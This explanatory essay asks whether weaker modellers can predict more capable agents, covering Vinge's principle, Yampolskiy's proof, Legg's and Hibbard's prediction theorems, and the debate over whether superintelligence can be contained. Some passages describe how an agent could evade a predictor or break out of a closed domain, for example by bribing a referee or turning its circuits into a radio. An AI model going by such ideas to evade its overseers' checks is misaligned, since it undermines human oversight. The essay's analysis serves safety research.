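# Predicting agents more capable than the predictor: actions, outcomes and goals

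## What does it mean to predict an agent?

The problem of predicting a more capable agent is what a forecaster can know in advance about a system that does a task better than the forecaster could. A novice who bets on a grandmaster to win a chess game usually wins the bet, so the result is at least partly predictable. But the novice cannot work out the grandmaster's moves beforehand, because anyone who could do that could play the moves and would be as good as a grandmaster. An engineer faces the same problem when she must decide whether to release a program that already writes better code than she does.

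The *modeller* is the person or program that makes the prediction. The *agent* is the system being predicted, provided that it chooses its actions according to the results it expects. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), describes how such a system chooses. The agent has a model of how probable a result Y is if it takes action X, written P(Y | X), and it selects an X that makes the preferred Y probable. A chess player chooses every move this way, but a falling rock is not an agent because it makes no choices.

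### Four forecasts about one game

Suppose an onlooker who barely plays chess watches Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) works through a very similar case, in which he is the weak player and plays perhaps two games a year. The onlooker can try to forecast four things.

One thing we could predict about a chess player like Kasparov is his next move. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and even a beginner can guess that Kasparov is more likely to push the pawn in front of his king than the pawn in front of his king's knight. A second is his whole sequence of moves, which is far harder to predict because the chance of a mistake grows with each move. Even an onlooker who had a 90% chance of predicting each move correctly, independently of the others, would get all forty moves of a longish game right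 only about 1.5% of the time. A third is the result, which is that Kasparov will win. A fourth is the aim behind his moves, which in chess is known to be checkmating the other king.

An observer can make the same forecast of two players' moves but different forecasts of their results. In a companion post, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is strong but no contender for the world title. The weak onlooker cannot tell the two levels of skill apart. He can only predict either man's next move by looking for the best move he sees himself, so in any given position he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore gets its content from his forecast of the result. He puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a loss or a draw would count against the belief.

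These forecasts fall into three levels:

- *Action-level prediction* is a forecast of the agent's exact next action, or of the whole sequence of actions (the *trajectory*).
- *Outcome-level prediction* is a forecast of the state that the agent's actions will bring about, whatever the actions are.
- *Goal-level prediction* is a forecast that the modeller derives from what the agent is trying to achieve, together with the agent's beliefs and abilities.

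The modeller chooses where to draw the line between action and outcome. A move that gives checkmate is both an action and the end of the game, and "Kasparov will have won a pawn by move 20" is an outcome if the forecaster doesn't specify the moves that win it. The important difference between forecasts is how much they leave unspecified.

Outcome-level and goal-level predictions are easier to confuse, since in chess they so often agree. An onlooker could predict a win from the results table alone, without learning what counts as winning. Someone who reasons from the goal can predict more, but can also go wrong in more ways. If Kasparov needs only a draw to take a match, the forecaster should expect quieter play. If he is playing a small child and wants the child to enjoy it, "Kasparov wins" may be a poor prediction, although his ability has not changed. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence*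 made a related point, that he could predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat indefinitely without knowing when the heating would switch on. So being able to predict an outcome without predicting the steps does not by itself show that an agent is clever.

### Three things that "more complex" can mean

People often say that a simple mind cannot predict a more complex one. This can mean at least three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

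On the first reading a complex thing is one that takes a long time to describe. The standard measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, define it for a string of symbols s as

K(s) = min{ℓ(p) : U(p) = s}.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(s) of a string s is the length ℓ(p) of the shortest program p that makes a universal computer U print s. The choice of computer hardly matters for long strings, because one machine can simulate another with a translation program of fixed length. A string of a million zeros has a very small Kolmogorov complexity. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

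"More complex" can also mean having more *capability*, which is how well an agent performs in a given domain. The *capability gap* is how much better the agent performs than the modeller in that domain, so Kasparov may be far better than the onlooker at chess but worse at plumbing. Some domains leave no room for a gap. Arbital gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which is small enough for a player to explore completely, so no player can be superhuman at it. Chess is a *rich* domain because extra computation keeps leading to better moves.

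The third reading is computing power, the amount of calculation the agent can carry out in a given time. Capability also depends on the quality of the agent's thinking. To illustrate this, Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He called a human-level mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a difference in the quality of the thinking. A weak chess player given a year for each move has a similar limitation, though a less severe one, since he can at least use the time to check his calculations.

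None of the three settles how hard the agent is to predict. An agent with a short description, for example, can still be hard to predict. A chess program that consists of the rules, a crude way of scoring positions, and an instruction to search as many continuations as the clock allows may take up only a few pages of code. A modeller can understand every line and still not know what the program will play in a given position without running it. Grassberger (2012), in *Randomness, Information, and Complexity*, describes a simpler case, a row of cells that a fixed rule updates step after step. The rule and the starting row take almost no space to write down, so the values that appear in the central cell have practically zero Kolmogorov complexity. Computing those values for N steps still takes a number of operations that grows with N². This property is called *logical depth*, which is roughly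 the time that the shortest program for an object needs to produce it.

Conversely, an agent can be easy to predict even if it has no short description. Imagine a machine that plays chess from a stored list of a thousand games whose moves were chosen by rolling dice. It resigns when the listed move is illegal, and starts the list again when it reaches the end. This machine has no short description, and any competent opponent will beat it. Yet after one pass through the list, an onlooker who has recorded the games can predict every move it makes, using a long record but only a short rule. Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, states more generally that a repeating string can have arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity and a trivial algorithm can still learn to predict it.

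A program can also waste computing power on a simple result. *Organized Complexity* (2016) notes that it is easy to write a short program that computes for a long time and then prints a thousand zeros. Similarly, a supercomputer could spend an hour analysing a chess position in which it has only one legal move. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) notes that a short running time doesn't guarantee simple behaviour either. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few fixed rules, where short and fast programs can behave in extremely complicated ways.

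Kasparov is hard for the onlooker to predict because he is more capable at chess. His brain need not have a longer description than the onlooker's, and it presumably does not use much more hardware.

### Calibration and informativeness

An onlooker who cannot name Kasparov's next move can still give probabilities for it. To be good, those probabilities must at least be *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often the events occur. If the onlooker gives many moves a 10% probability over many games, Kasparov should play about one in ten of them.

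Calibration is a much weaker requirement than it sounds. Suppose an onlooker gives each of the 20 legal opening moves in chess a probability of 5%. Exactly one of them will be played, so events given a 5% probability happen 5% of the time, and the forecast is perfectly calibrated. It would be just as well calibrated if the player were a toddler or a random number generator, because the onlooker only has to count the legal moves.

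It lacks *informativeness*, the ability to distinguish what will happen from what will not. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between calibration and informativeness with a quiz of ten yes-or-no questions. One contestant is 90% sure of each answer and gets nine right, while another is 80% sure and gets eight right. Both are calibrated, but the first knows more and so gives more informative answers.

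Statisticians make the same distinction. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) reports a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a number μ from a bell curve centred on zero, then drew the observation from a bell curve centred on μ with variance 1. The "ideal" forecaster saw μ each time and issued the curve from which the observation was drawn. The "climatological" forecaster never saw μ and always issued a wider curve, centred on zero with variance 2, like someone who forecasts the long-run average weather every morning. Both passed a standard graphical check for calibration with practically the same result. The paper therefore recommends also judging forecasts by their *sharpness*, meaning how concentrated they are: "the sharper the better, subject to calibration".

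An onlooker can predict a chess master's first move the way a climatological forecaster predicts the weather, by using past frequencies. Looking up how often masters play each of the 20 possible first moves takes no skill at chess, and the resulting forecast is calibrated for masters in general and much more informative than assigning 5% to each move. The method gets worse as the game goes on, because most positions after the opening have never occurred before and have no frequencies to look up.

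Calibration has an odd feature as a measure, too. A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* asked about a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. A forecast of 50% heads and 50% tails is calibrated, because of the two events with that label exactly one always happens. Change the forecast to 49.9% and 50.1% and the calibration is suddenly terrible, since the "49.9%" event now happens 99% of the time. Another reader answered with a smoother measure,

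C = −log p(x) − H(p),

where p(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened and H(p) is the average surprise that the forecast itself implies. On this measure the 49.9% forecast is off by only about 0.003 of a bit. But the equal-odds forecast still scores a perfect zero whatever happens, so the repair does nothing about its emptiness. When somebody reports that a weak modeller's forecasts of a strong agent are well calibrated, one should always ask how much better they are than equal odds, or than a table of past frequencies.

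### The story nobody could write

The modern worry about predicting more capable agents goes back to a manuscript by Vinge that was rejected. In 1966 he published a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence had been surgically raised to human level. He thought the important sequel would be about the first human with an amplified mind. He once submitted a similar story to the magazine editor John W. Campbell, whose rejection letter, by Vinge's account, began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

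Vinge thought this was a problem for anyone who tries to imagine an intelligence greater than their own. In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in Lightspeed magazine, he recalled telling a 1982 artificial intelligence conference that what followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He first used the word "singularity" for it at that conference. He said a person from today could bring Mark Twain into the present by time machine and explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but could not explain it to a goldfish. By 1993 Vinge was describing science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future".

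The goldfish comparison is a much stronger claim than Campbell's letter needs. A novelist has to put the amplified character's ideas on the page, which requires predicting actions, and cannot write down ideas he cannot have. He could still write, credibly, that the character got rich. A goldfish cannot do even that, because it has no notion of money. The chess onlooker is in the novelist's position, since he knows the rules and what winning is. The anecdote does not settle whether people would be to a superhuman AI what the onlooker is to Kasparov or what the goldfish is to Twain. Vinge also passed on a qualification from a friend in robotics, that the future is not unintelligible to someone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", so the point beyond which the future cannot be understood, if there is one, depends on the modeller.

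Three claims come out of all this, and each could be true without the others:

1. Exact actions are out of reach. The usual statement is *Vinge's principle*: in domains too rich for known perfect play, a less capable modeller cannot predict a more capable agent's exact actions.
2. Outcomes and goals are not out of reach. In the bolder version, called *Vingean uncertainty*, greater capability in the agent makes the modeller less sure of the next action and more sure of the final result.
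3. Bounded modellers, meaning any with limited time, memory and skill, can still say something useful about actions.

Yudkowsky illustrates the last claim with a few examples from his own very limited understanding of chess. He can predict that Kasparov will not make a move that allows checkmate on the next turn if Kasparov can avoid it. He can also predict, much less reliably, that Kasparov will not leave his queen where an opponent can take it. That prediction will usually be right, and the exceptions will mostly be queen sacrifices whose point Yudkowsky has not seen.

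## Does being less capable rule out predicting exact actions?

The case against predicting exact actions rests mostly on one short argument. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives it for Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Suppose that a weaker player, the modeller, can name the move Deep Blue would make in every position.
2. At each turn in her own games, she can then work out what Deep Blue would play, and play it.
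3. Against any given opponent her games go just as Deep Blue's would, so she plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. But she is weaker than Deep Blue. So she cannot name its move in every position.

This is the *copying argument*, and Vinge's principle extends its conclusion to every domain too complex for anyone to know perfect play. If she cannot name every move, she must go wrong in at least one position, but she may still be right about nearly all the others.

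*What is Vinge's principle?*, an explainer from the website AISafety.info, notes that the principle takes its name from the difficulty Vinge met as a fiction writer. People who build agents face the same difficulty. Arbital concludes that a designer, whether a person or a program, who approves a more capable successor must do so without knowing exactly what the successor will observe or do.

### Yampolskiy's proof

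In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the same reasoning into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

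Yampolskiy's claim is narrower than his proof makes it sound. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. Under this definition, a system is still unpredictable if a modeller predicts its actions correctly most of the time, or can only predict something as vague as "some pawn move on the left". Yampolskiy also grants that forecasts can be better than random. The subtitle of the 2020 journal version, also called *Unpredictability of AI*, reflects the narrower claim by referring to predicting "all actions" of a smarter agent.

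How much the proof establishes depends on what "smarter" means. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey, lists the result as proven but not rigorous, with the query "definition of superhuman?" beside it. Arbital defines a superintelligence as strictly better than all humans on every cognitive problem. Nothing can literally meet that definition, because humans can already give the right answer to 7 × 8 and no answer is better. If "smarter" means better over a wide range of problems, a superintelligence can exist, but a person can make many of the same decisions without being as smart. The proof reaches a contradiction only if she makes all of the same decisions, or enough of them to perform as well.

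Yampolskiy also offers a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. The proof doesn't support this. When a chess player has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it as well as a master can. Yampolskiy also cites computability theory, but the theorems he cites concern procedures that would work for any program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, points out that engineers routinely predict some consequences of running a particular program.

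### What the copying argument takes for granted

The argument goes through only if five things hold:

- The modeller is right about every position, or at least about every position that comes up in play.
- She makes each prediction in advance of the move.
- She makes it within the agent's own time limit.
- She has the power to carry out the action she predicts.
- She and the agent act in one shared domain, and that is the domain in which she is weaker.

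Suppose first that she is right about most positions but not all. Let p be the chance that Deep Blue beats a certain opponent, and q the chance that the modeller beats the same opponent by playing her predictions. Her game is identical to Deep Blue's until her first wrong prediction, so the results can differ only in games where she makes one. Therefore

p − q ≤ P(at least one wrong prediction) ≤ expected number of wrong predictions per game.

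If Deep Blue wins every game and the modeller wins one in five, their win rates differ by 0.8. She must then make at least 0.8 wrong predictions per game on average, which is 2% of the moves in a 40-move game. The copying argument therefore does not rule out a much weaker player who predicts 98% of Deep Blue's moves.

Such a player would have to be unlucky in where her errors fall, but not extremely unlucky. Suppose a modeller matches 36 of Deep Blue's 40 moves and misses the four that decide the game. In each of those four positions, Deep Blue's move keeps the win, while hers gives her only an even chance of keeping it. Her chance of keeping the win through all four is (1/2)⁴, so she predicts 90% of the actions but wins only about 6% of the games, while Deep Blue wins them all. If her four misses had come in positions with two equally good moves, she would have won every game with the same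 90% accuracy.

A weak player's prediction errors do tend to fall on the moves that matter most. The onlooker in *Belief in Intelligence* can only guess at the best move, so he will predict Kasparov correctly when his own judgement is good enough to find it, such as when Kasparov simply recaptures a piece. He will be wrong when Kasparov has seen something better, and those are the moves that make Kasparov the stronger player. The onlooker can therefore predict a high proportion of moves correctly and still be a much weaker player than Kasparov.

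The copying argument also applies only to predictions made in advance. Many people can follow a brilliant chess move once an annotator has explained it, even though they could never have found it themselves. Because they understand the move only after seeing it, they can't use that understanding to play, and the argument doesn't apply to them. Similarly, a programmer reviewing code written by a more capable program needs to be able to judge the code once she sees it, but she doesn't need to have predicted it.

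More time makes a bigger difference. A reader of Arbital's entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's computations on paper and so predict its exact moves. This is right in principle, and the entry allows for it, since it says only that programmers give up the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". In practice, nobody could do it by hand. If a program performs a billion elementary steps per move, a person doing one step a second would need about 32 years for each move. But with a copy of the program and a decent computer, a week per move may be ample. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on free will and physics, makes the general point that one agent, Alice, needs only a bit more computing power than another, Bob, to predict his choices.

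The claim that a less capable modeller cannot predict exact actions holds only when she and the agent have equal time. If she has a week for each move and Deep Blue has three minutes, she can use the week to play as well as Deep Blue does in three minutes. She is weaker at tournament speed but not at correspondence chess, so any statement of a capability gap needs a time limit. Her slow predictions may be useless if Deep Blue has already moved. They are more useful to someone who knows what inputs the program will meet and can run a copy on them before its release.

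Chess also makes it easy to overlook the copying argument's assumption that the predictor can carry out the actions it predicts, because anyone can move a piece. A retired tennis coach may know exactly where a champion will serve but be unable to hit the serve. A clerk who knows an investment fund's trading rule could predict every purchase but couldn't make the purchases without the fund's money. When an agent outperforms the predictor because of strength, money or access, the copying argument gives no reason to think that the agent's choices are hard to predict.

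Finally, Vinge's principle applies only when the agent is more capable in the domain of the action being predicted. The world chess champion's flatmate may be worse at chess but still know exactly what the champion will have for breakfast. People usually state the principle in terms of "more intelligent" and "less intelligent" agents, as if one ranking covered every domain.

Being unable to predict an agent does not show that it is more capable than the predictor. Two equally strong players often prefer different moves in the same position. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a program that could surprise people while being less competent than they are overall, because it searches a part of the space of strategies that they find hard to handle. The entry suggests that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things fit this description.

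### Games with known best play

Vinge's principle has an exception for domains where people already know the best play. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes such a domain as "extremely simple and sufficiently closed". In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect program plays no better than an adult who knows the basic strategies, so the copying argument does not apply.

She may still be unable to predict the program's exact moves. All nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides then play correctly, so a perfect program may start anywhere. Once she has two in a row, though, the program must block her unless it can win at once, and she can usually predict which square it will take. Knowing the best play tells her which moves are good enough, which gives her an exact prediction only when there is just one such move.

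There are also hard problems on which no agent can be much better than another. Arbital describes one whose solution is a single inaccessible peak in a flat valley. Guessing a long random password is similar, because a wrong guess gives no hint of which guess to try next, so greater intelligence hardly helps. Intelligence does help in rich domains such as chess. As a practical test, *What is Vinge's principle?* treats a domain as rich if people keep discovering better strategies in it.

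A domain is closed if the agent's only options are the legal moves. *real is rich*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, lists other things a player could do in a real game of chess, such as switching the pieces while the opponent looks away, bribing the referee or sabotaging the cameras. Arbital's tic-tac-toe program could in theory turn its own circuits into a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. This is far-fetched for tic-tac-toe, but a modeller who relies on the exception has to check what the program can physically do, which she can't learn from the rules of the game.

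### The argument from world models

The copying argument compares how well two agents perform, while *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, starts from what they know. The post treats intelligence as the general ability to act adaptively toward plausible goals in many contexts. To do this for long in a complicated environment, an agent needs a good *world model*, an internal representation of how the environment works and the effects of the agent's actions. More intelligent agents therefore have better world models.

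The post next argues that a less intelligent modeller cannot predict the agent's actions. The agent chooses the action that ranks highest given its world model and values, so predicting the action requires accounting for that world model. The modeller's own world model is worse, and a worse model cannot accurately reproduce a better one. The post compares this argument to Yampolskiy's proof and adds that prediction gets harder with every gain in intelligence, even below the level of superintelligence.

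The modeller only has to identify the action the agent rates highest, so the argument is weak where it assumes she must reproduce the agent's whole world model. Suppose the agent gives each available action a value, and let m be the margin between the best action and the second best. If each of the modeller's own estimates is off by less than m/2, she will pick the same best action. A crude model can therefore do very well when the margin is large and fail when it is small. For example, if a chess program rates retaking a queen at +1.0 pawns and its next-best move at −8.0, the margin is 9, and a modeller whose estimates are off by four pawns still predicts the move. If the program rates two quiet moves at +0.30 and +0.25, an error of 0.03 on each may be enough to make her predict the wrong one.

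The modeller also needs only the parts of the world model that bear on the situations that come up. A nurse who knows far less medicine than a consultant may still know which antibiotic he will prescribe for a common infection, because she has watched him do it fifty times. A modeller can know less about the world than the agent does and still know a good deal about the agent, whereas the post treats a worse model as if it had to be worse everywhere. A modeller with a copy of a chess program's opening book (its stored list of replies) can name the program's first moves exactly without understanding the reasons for them.

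Prediction also doesn't always get harder as the agent improves. As a pupil gets better at arithmetic, his answers get closer to the correct ones, which anyone can find with a calculator. His early mistakes were much harder to predict. The post's claim that prediction gets harder as capability increases is more plausible where the modeller has no independent way of finding the right answer, as in most chess positions.

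Still, not knowing the agent's beliefs can be a serious obstacle. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves a theorem about an agent that learns its environment has changed but not exactly how. In the worst case, the agent could interpret the change in any way at all, and an observer who knows only its past behaviour cannot predict its choice in any context. The theorem applies even if the observer is cleverer than the agent, so it supports the post's emphasis on world models more than its emphasis on intelligence.

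The LessWrong post argues against the idea that a less intelligent modeller might make up for a less accurate model with a simpler or faster one. It says that most complicated environments put agents under pressure to be fast and economical as well as accurate. A more intelligent agent has probably faced more of this pressure, so it has fewer inefficiencies for the modeller to exploit. The post adds that artificial neural networks are already much faster than people.

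This is a fair answer to someone who hopes to out-think the agent unaided. But it rests on an expectation about how agents develop, and the post calls a simpler or faster predictor conceivable, though implausible in practice. A proof by contradiction would have to rule out such a predictor entirely. The answer also does little to rule out prediction by someone who runs a copy of the agent on her own computer, or by someone who only wants to predict a narrow part of its behaviour.

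### Strategies that nobody has thought of

In chess, the modeller can at least list the legal moves, one of which Deep Blue will play. Outside games, she often has no such list. Arbital calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds, so that it may do something they never considered. The modeller then cannot even assign equal odds to every option, because she cannot count the options. Based on Vinge's principle, Arbital takes superhuman performance in a rich domain as strong evidence that an agent is uncontainable there.

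In a stronger form, people would not recognise the strategy as a good one even if they saw it beforehand. The related entry *strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking somebody from the 10th century how a person of the 20th might cool a house. He could suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but not air conditioning. Even if he hit on the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, he wouldn't expect it to cool anything until someone told him how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a strategy she didn't foresee may need background facts to judge it, and may have to get them from the agent.

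The man from the 10th century in this example lacks knowledge, though he may be as clever as any modern engineer. The copying argument does not fit his situation well. With the blueprint and a workshop that could follow it, he could build the machine and cool his house, but he would have predicted the design without predicting its purpose.

Whether people today are in his position depends on the domain. The entry gives two reasons to think they sometimes are. One is that human psychology, for example, is complicated and poorly understood, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it. The other is that people in the 10th century could not have foreseen the methods of the 20th, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to have found all the true laws of nature.

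Some domains, however, seem well understood. Chemists know the rules of their subject precisely enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, proposed using the laws of physics in the same way to rule out some of the things a dominant AI might do. A modeller who does this still cannot list all the agent's remaining options.

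## What do theorems prove about small predictors of larger systems?

The copying argument depends on loose terms such as "smarter", but there are also exact theorems about which programs can predict which others. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg studied infinite sequences of 0s and 1s generated by programs. A predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It *learns* a sequence if every guess after some point is right. Legg set no limit on a predictor's time or memory, or on how many bits it reads before its mistakes stop.

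### Simple predictors and complex sequences

A very simple predictor can learn some sequences that are far more complex than itself. For example, a program that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence that starts with a record of a million coin tosses and continues with zeros forever. The sequence almost certainly has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, yet the program makes no mistakes after its millionth guess. The record of coin tosses could be any length, so there is no limit to the complexity of the sequences this program can learn.

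The same program never makes a correct guess on the sequence 1, 1, 1, …, which is about as simple as a sequence can be. Legg proves that every predictor has a sequence on which it always fails, and he shows how to construct one. Run the predictor p before it has read anything, and write down the opposite of its guess as the first bit. Then run p on that bit, write down the opposite of its new guess, and carry on in the same way:

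x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), …

Logicians call this trick *diagonalisation*. Suppose p guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last bit it read. The construction gives 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and p is wrong every time, although the sequence is easy to continue.

To generate the sequence, a program needs only a copy of p and a few lines that reverse its output. Therefore

K(x) ≤ K(p) + c,

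where c is a constant that does not depend on p. The sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, and it may be much simpler. This is not what people usually have in mind when they say that a simple mind cannot predict a complex one. Legg's theorem shows that every predictor fails on something of about its own size or smaller.

Random guessing doesn't get around the problem. If p guesses randomly, the construction estimates the probability of each guess by simulating p, then outputs whichever bit p is less likely to guess. In effect, p then does no better than a coin toss. Legg credits the statistician A. P. Dawid with an earlier version of this point, that every statistical forecasting system is badly calibrated on some sequence.

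### The price of generality

Since no predictor can learn every sequence, Legg asks what it takes to learn every sequence whose complexity is at most n. He proves that such a predictor must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity n or less.
2. The diagonal sequence for p is one that p cannot learn, so its complexity must be greater than n.
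3. But its complexity is at most K(p) + c, so K(p) is greater than n − c.

A predictor only a little larger than this is enough. It runs every program of length n or less side by side and stores one number, h, the number of those programs that produce bits forever. After reading k bits, it waits until h programs have each produced k + 1 bits. It then picks a program whose first k output bits match the sequence and predicts that program's next bit. Storing h takes at most about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 1,021 bits for n = 1,000.

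The bound applies to a predictor that must succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity, so it matters to someone who wants one test for all possible systems. It does not constrain a modeller who wants to predict only one agent. With luck, a predictor far simpler than the agent might be enough, and Legg shows that for any single sequence she never needs a predictor much more complex than the sequence itself.

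For large enough n, a given formal system also contains no proof that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity n or less, even though such predictors exist. Suppose a program searches through all the system's proofs until it finds one of this kind, then prints the predictor. The program is short, because only the number n changes from one version to the next. But a predictor that learns all these sequences must have a complexity of about n, and a short program cannot print something that complex. The search therefore cannot succeed when n is large. Legg thinks the limit is on the order of n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system.

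Legg's results above concern the length of programs, and they look quite different if we consider computing power. One short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate, at least from some point on. It runs all programs of length n or less for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and copies one that matches the sequence so far. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* compares the 2ⁿ limit with Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations, which 2ⁿ exceeds for n above 400. Hibbard concludes that Legg's short predictor can learn any sequence our universe can generate, but needs too much computing time to run in our universe. In practice, computing power limits the prediction of physical systems more than the predictor's complexity does.

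### When would an agent act like the diagonal sequence?

The sequence that defeats p comes from a program that runs p and does the opposite of what p predicts. Similarly, if an engineer wires a lamp to turn on whenever a supercomputer outputs "off", and off whenever it outputs "on", the supercomputer's predictions will always be wrong, even though the lamp is not more capable. The supercomputer could still predict the lamp perfectly if its forecast didn't reach the lamp.

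An agent resembles the lamp only if it knows the forecast, or can work it out, before it acts, and gains more from proving the forecast wrong than it loses by changing its action. Deep Blue meets neither condition. It has no access to the onlooker's guesses, and if it had exactly one winning move, avoiding that move because somebody expected it would give up the win. A footballer taking a penalty is much closer to the diagonal sequence, since he scores more often when the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. So is a fraudster who has stolen a copy of a bank's screening software and can test payments on it until one passes.

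Hibbard models such contests as a game between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round both output a bit, and each can use the other's earlier bits. The predictor wins if the bits match, and otherwise the evader wins. A program that is good at predicting becomes good at evading if it reverses its output, and vice versa.

Hibbard proves that, for any computable limit on running time, some predictor eventually wins every round against every evader that stays within the limit. This predictor works much like Legg's short predictor. In round n it runs all evader programs up to length n on the history of the game, discards those whose output doesn't match the real evader's past moves, and predicts the next move of the first program left. Each wrong program fails at its first mismatch, and after enough rounds the predictor makes no more mistakes. By symmetry, some evader eventually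 wins every round against every predictor that stays within the limit.

The winner in either role needs a huge advantage in computing power, enough to simulate all possible opponents. To see whether a modest advantage also matters, Hibbard ran experiments with programs that use a lookup table to learn an opponent's habits. The tables started at the same size, and each grew when its program won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one program ended up with all the computing resources and kept them. This is some evidence that the program with the larger table wins, but the rules also gave early winners larger tables, which would magnify any small advantage.

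An evader with little computing power can still win half the rounds, on average, against any predictor if it chooses each bit by a truly random coin toss. Numbers that only look random don't give the same protection, because a predictor with enough computing power can learn the rule that produces them. In Hibbard's experiments, neither program could keep all the resources once he made random choices frequent enough. Choosing at random is a good defence only if the agent's options are about equally good. A footballer taking a penalty can toss a coin to choose a corner of the goal, but a chess player who chose moves that way would lose.

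### Could one program check every other program for harm?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies a theorem by Alan Turing to AI safety. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. One way to prove this is by diagonalisation. If a checker that solved the problem existed, somebody could make it wrong by writing a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, stopping if the prediction is "runs for ever" and running for ever if it is "stops".

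The 2021 paper uses the halting problem to prove that no checker can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation, and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so the checker could tell us whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

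To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that the world could give it any input. They conclude that no single procedure can decide in every case whether such a machine will cause harm.

This proof does not rely on the machine being more intelligent than its checker. A checker far more capable than the machine would fail in the same way, and so would a superintelligence that tried to check every program people write. So the theorem does not support Vinge's principle.

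In the reply that CSER published, Jaime Sevilla and John Burden give examples of programs that people can predict even though no procedure works for all programs. One that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and engineers have proved that a whole operating system does what its designers specified. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an Effective Altruism Forum essay about predicting advanced AI, note that manufacturers make reliable calculators although no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will always behave like a calculator.

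Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those for train scheduling. They doubt this will help with superintelligence, because a machine meant to solve problems like epidemics and poverty can't have such restrictions on its program or inputs. Sevilla and Burden answer that designers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary. They add that a person with pencil and paper can also run any program, but people choose what to calculate for a reason.

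Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of this reply but put the burden of proof on the engineers. They note that language models can already simulate any computation, at least with external storage, and that nobody has a promising method for building highly intelligent systems that can't. But a laptop can also run any program, within the limits of its memory, and people still know what its calculator app will do. The important question is whether the system's harmful actions depend on a computation whose result nobody can foresee.

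Prediction is also much easier when there is a deadline. It may be impossible to determine whether a program will ever stop, but it is easy to find out whether it will stop within a million steps by running it for that long. Similarly, a modeller who runs a copy of an agent on the right inputs can find out whether it will do harm in the next hour, provided she can recognise harm. For most practical forecasts, then, the difficulty is getting the right inputs and enough computing power.

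The resources required may still be enormous. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with *busy beavers*, simple machines that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before they stop. The best five-state machine they cite runs for 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, researchers believed that about 40 other five-state machines never stop but had not proved it. For any given number of states, some program can determine whether a machine is a busy beaver, but the program's complexity must grow without limit as the number of states grows. This resembles Legg's bound because in both cases a single program has to deal correctly with every system up to a certain size.

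### The self-prediction argument

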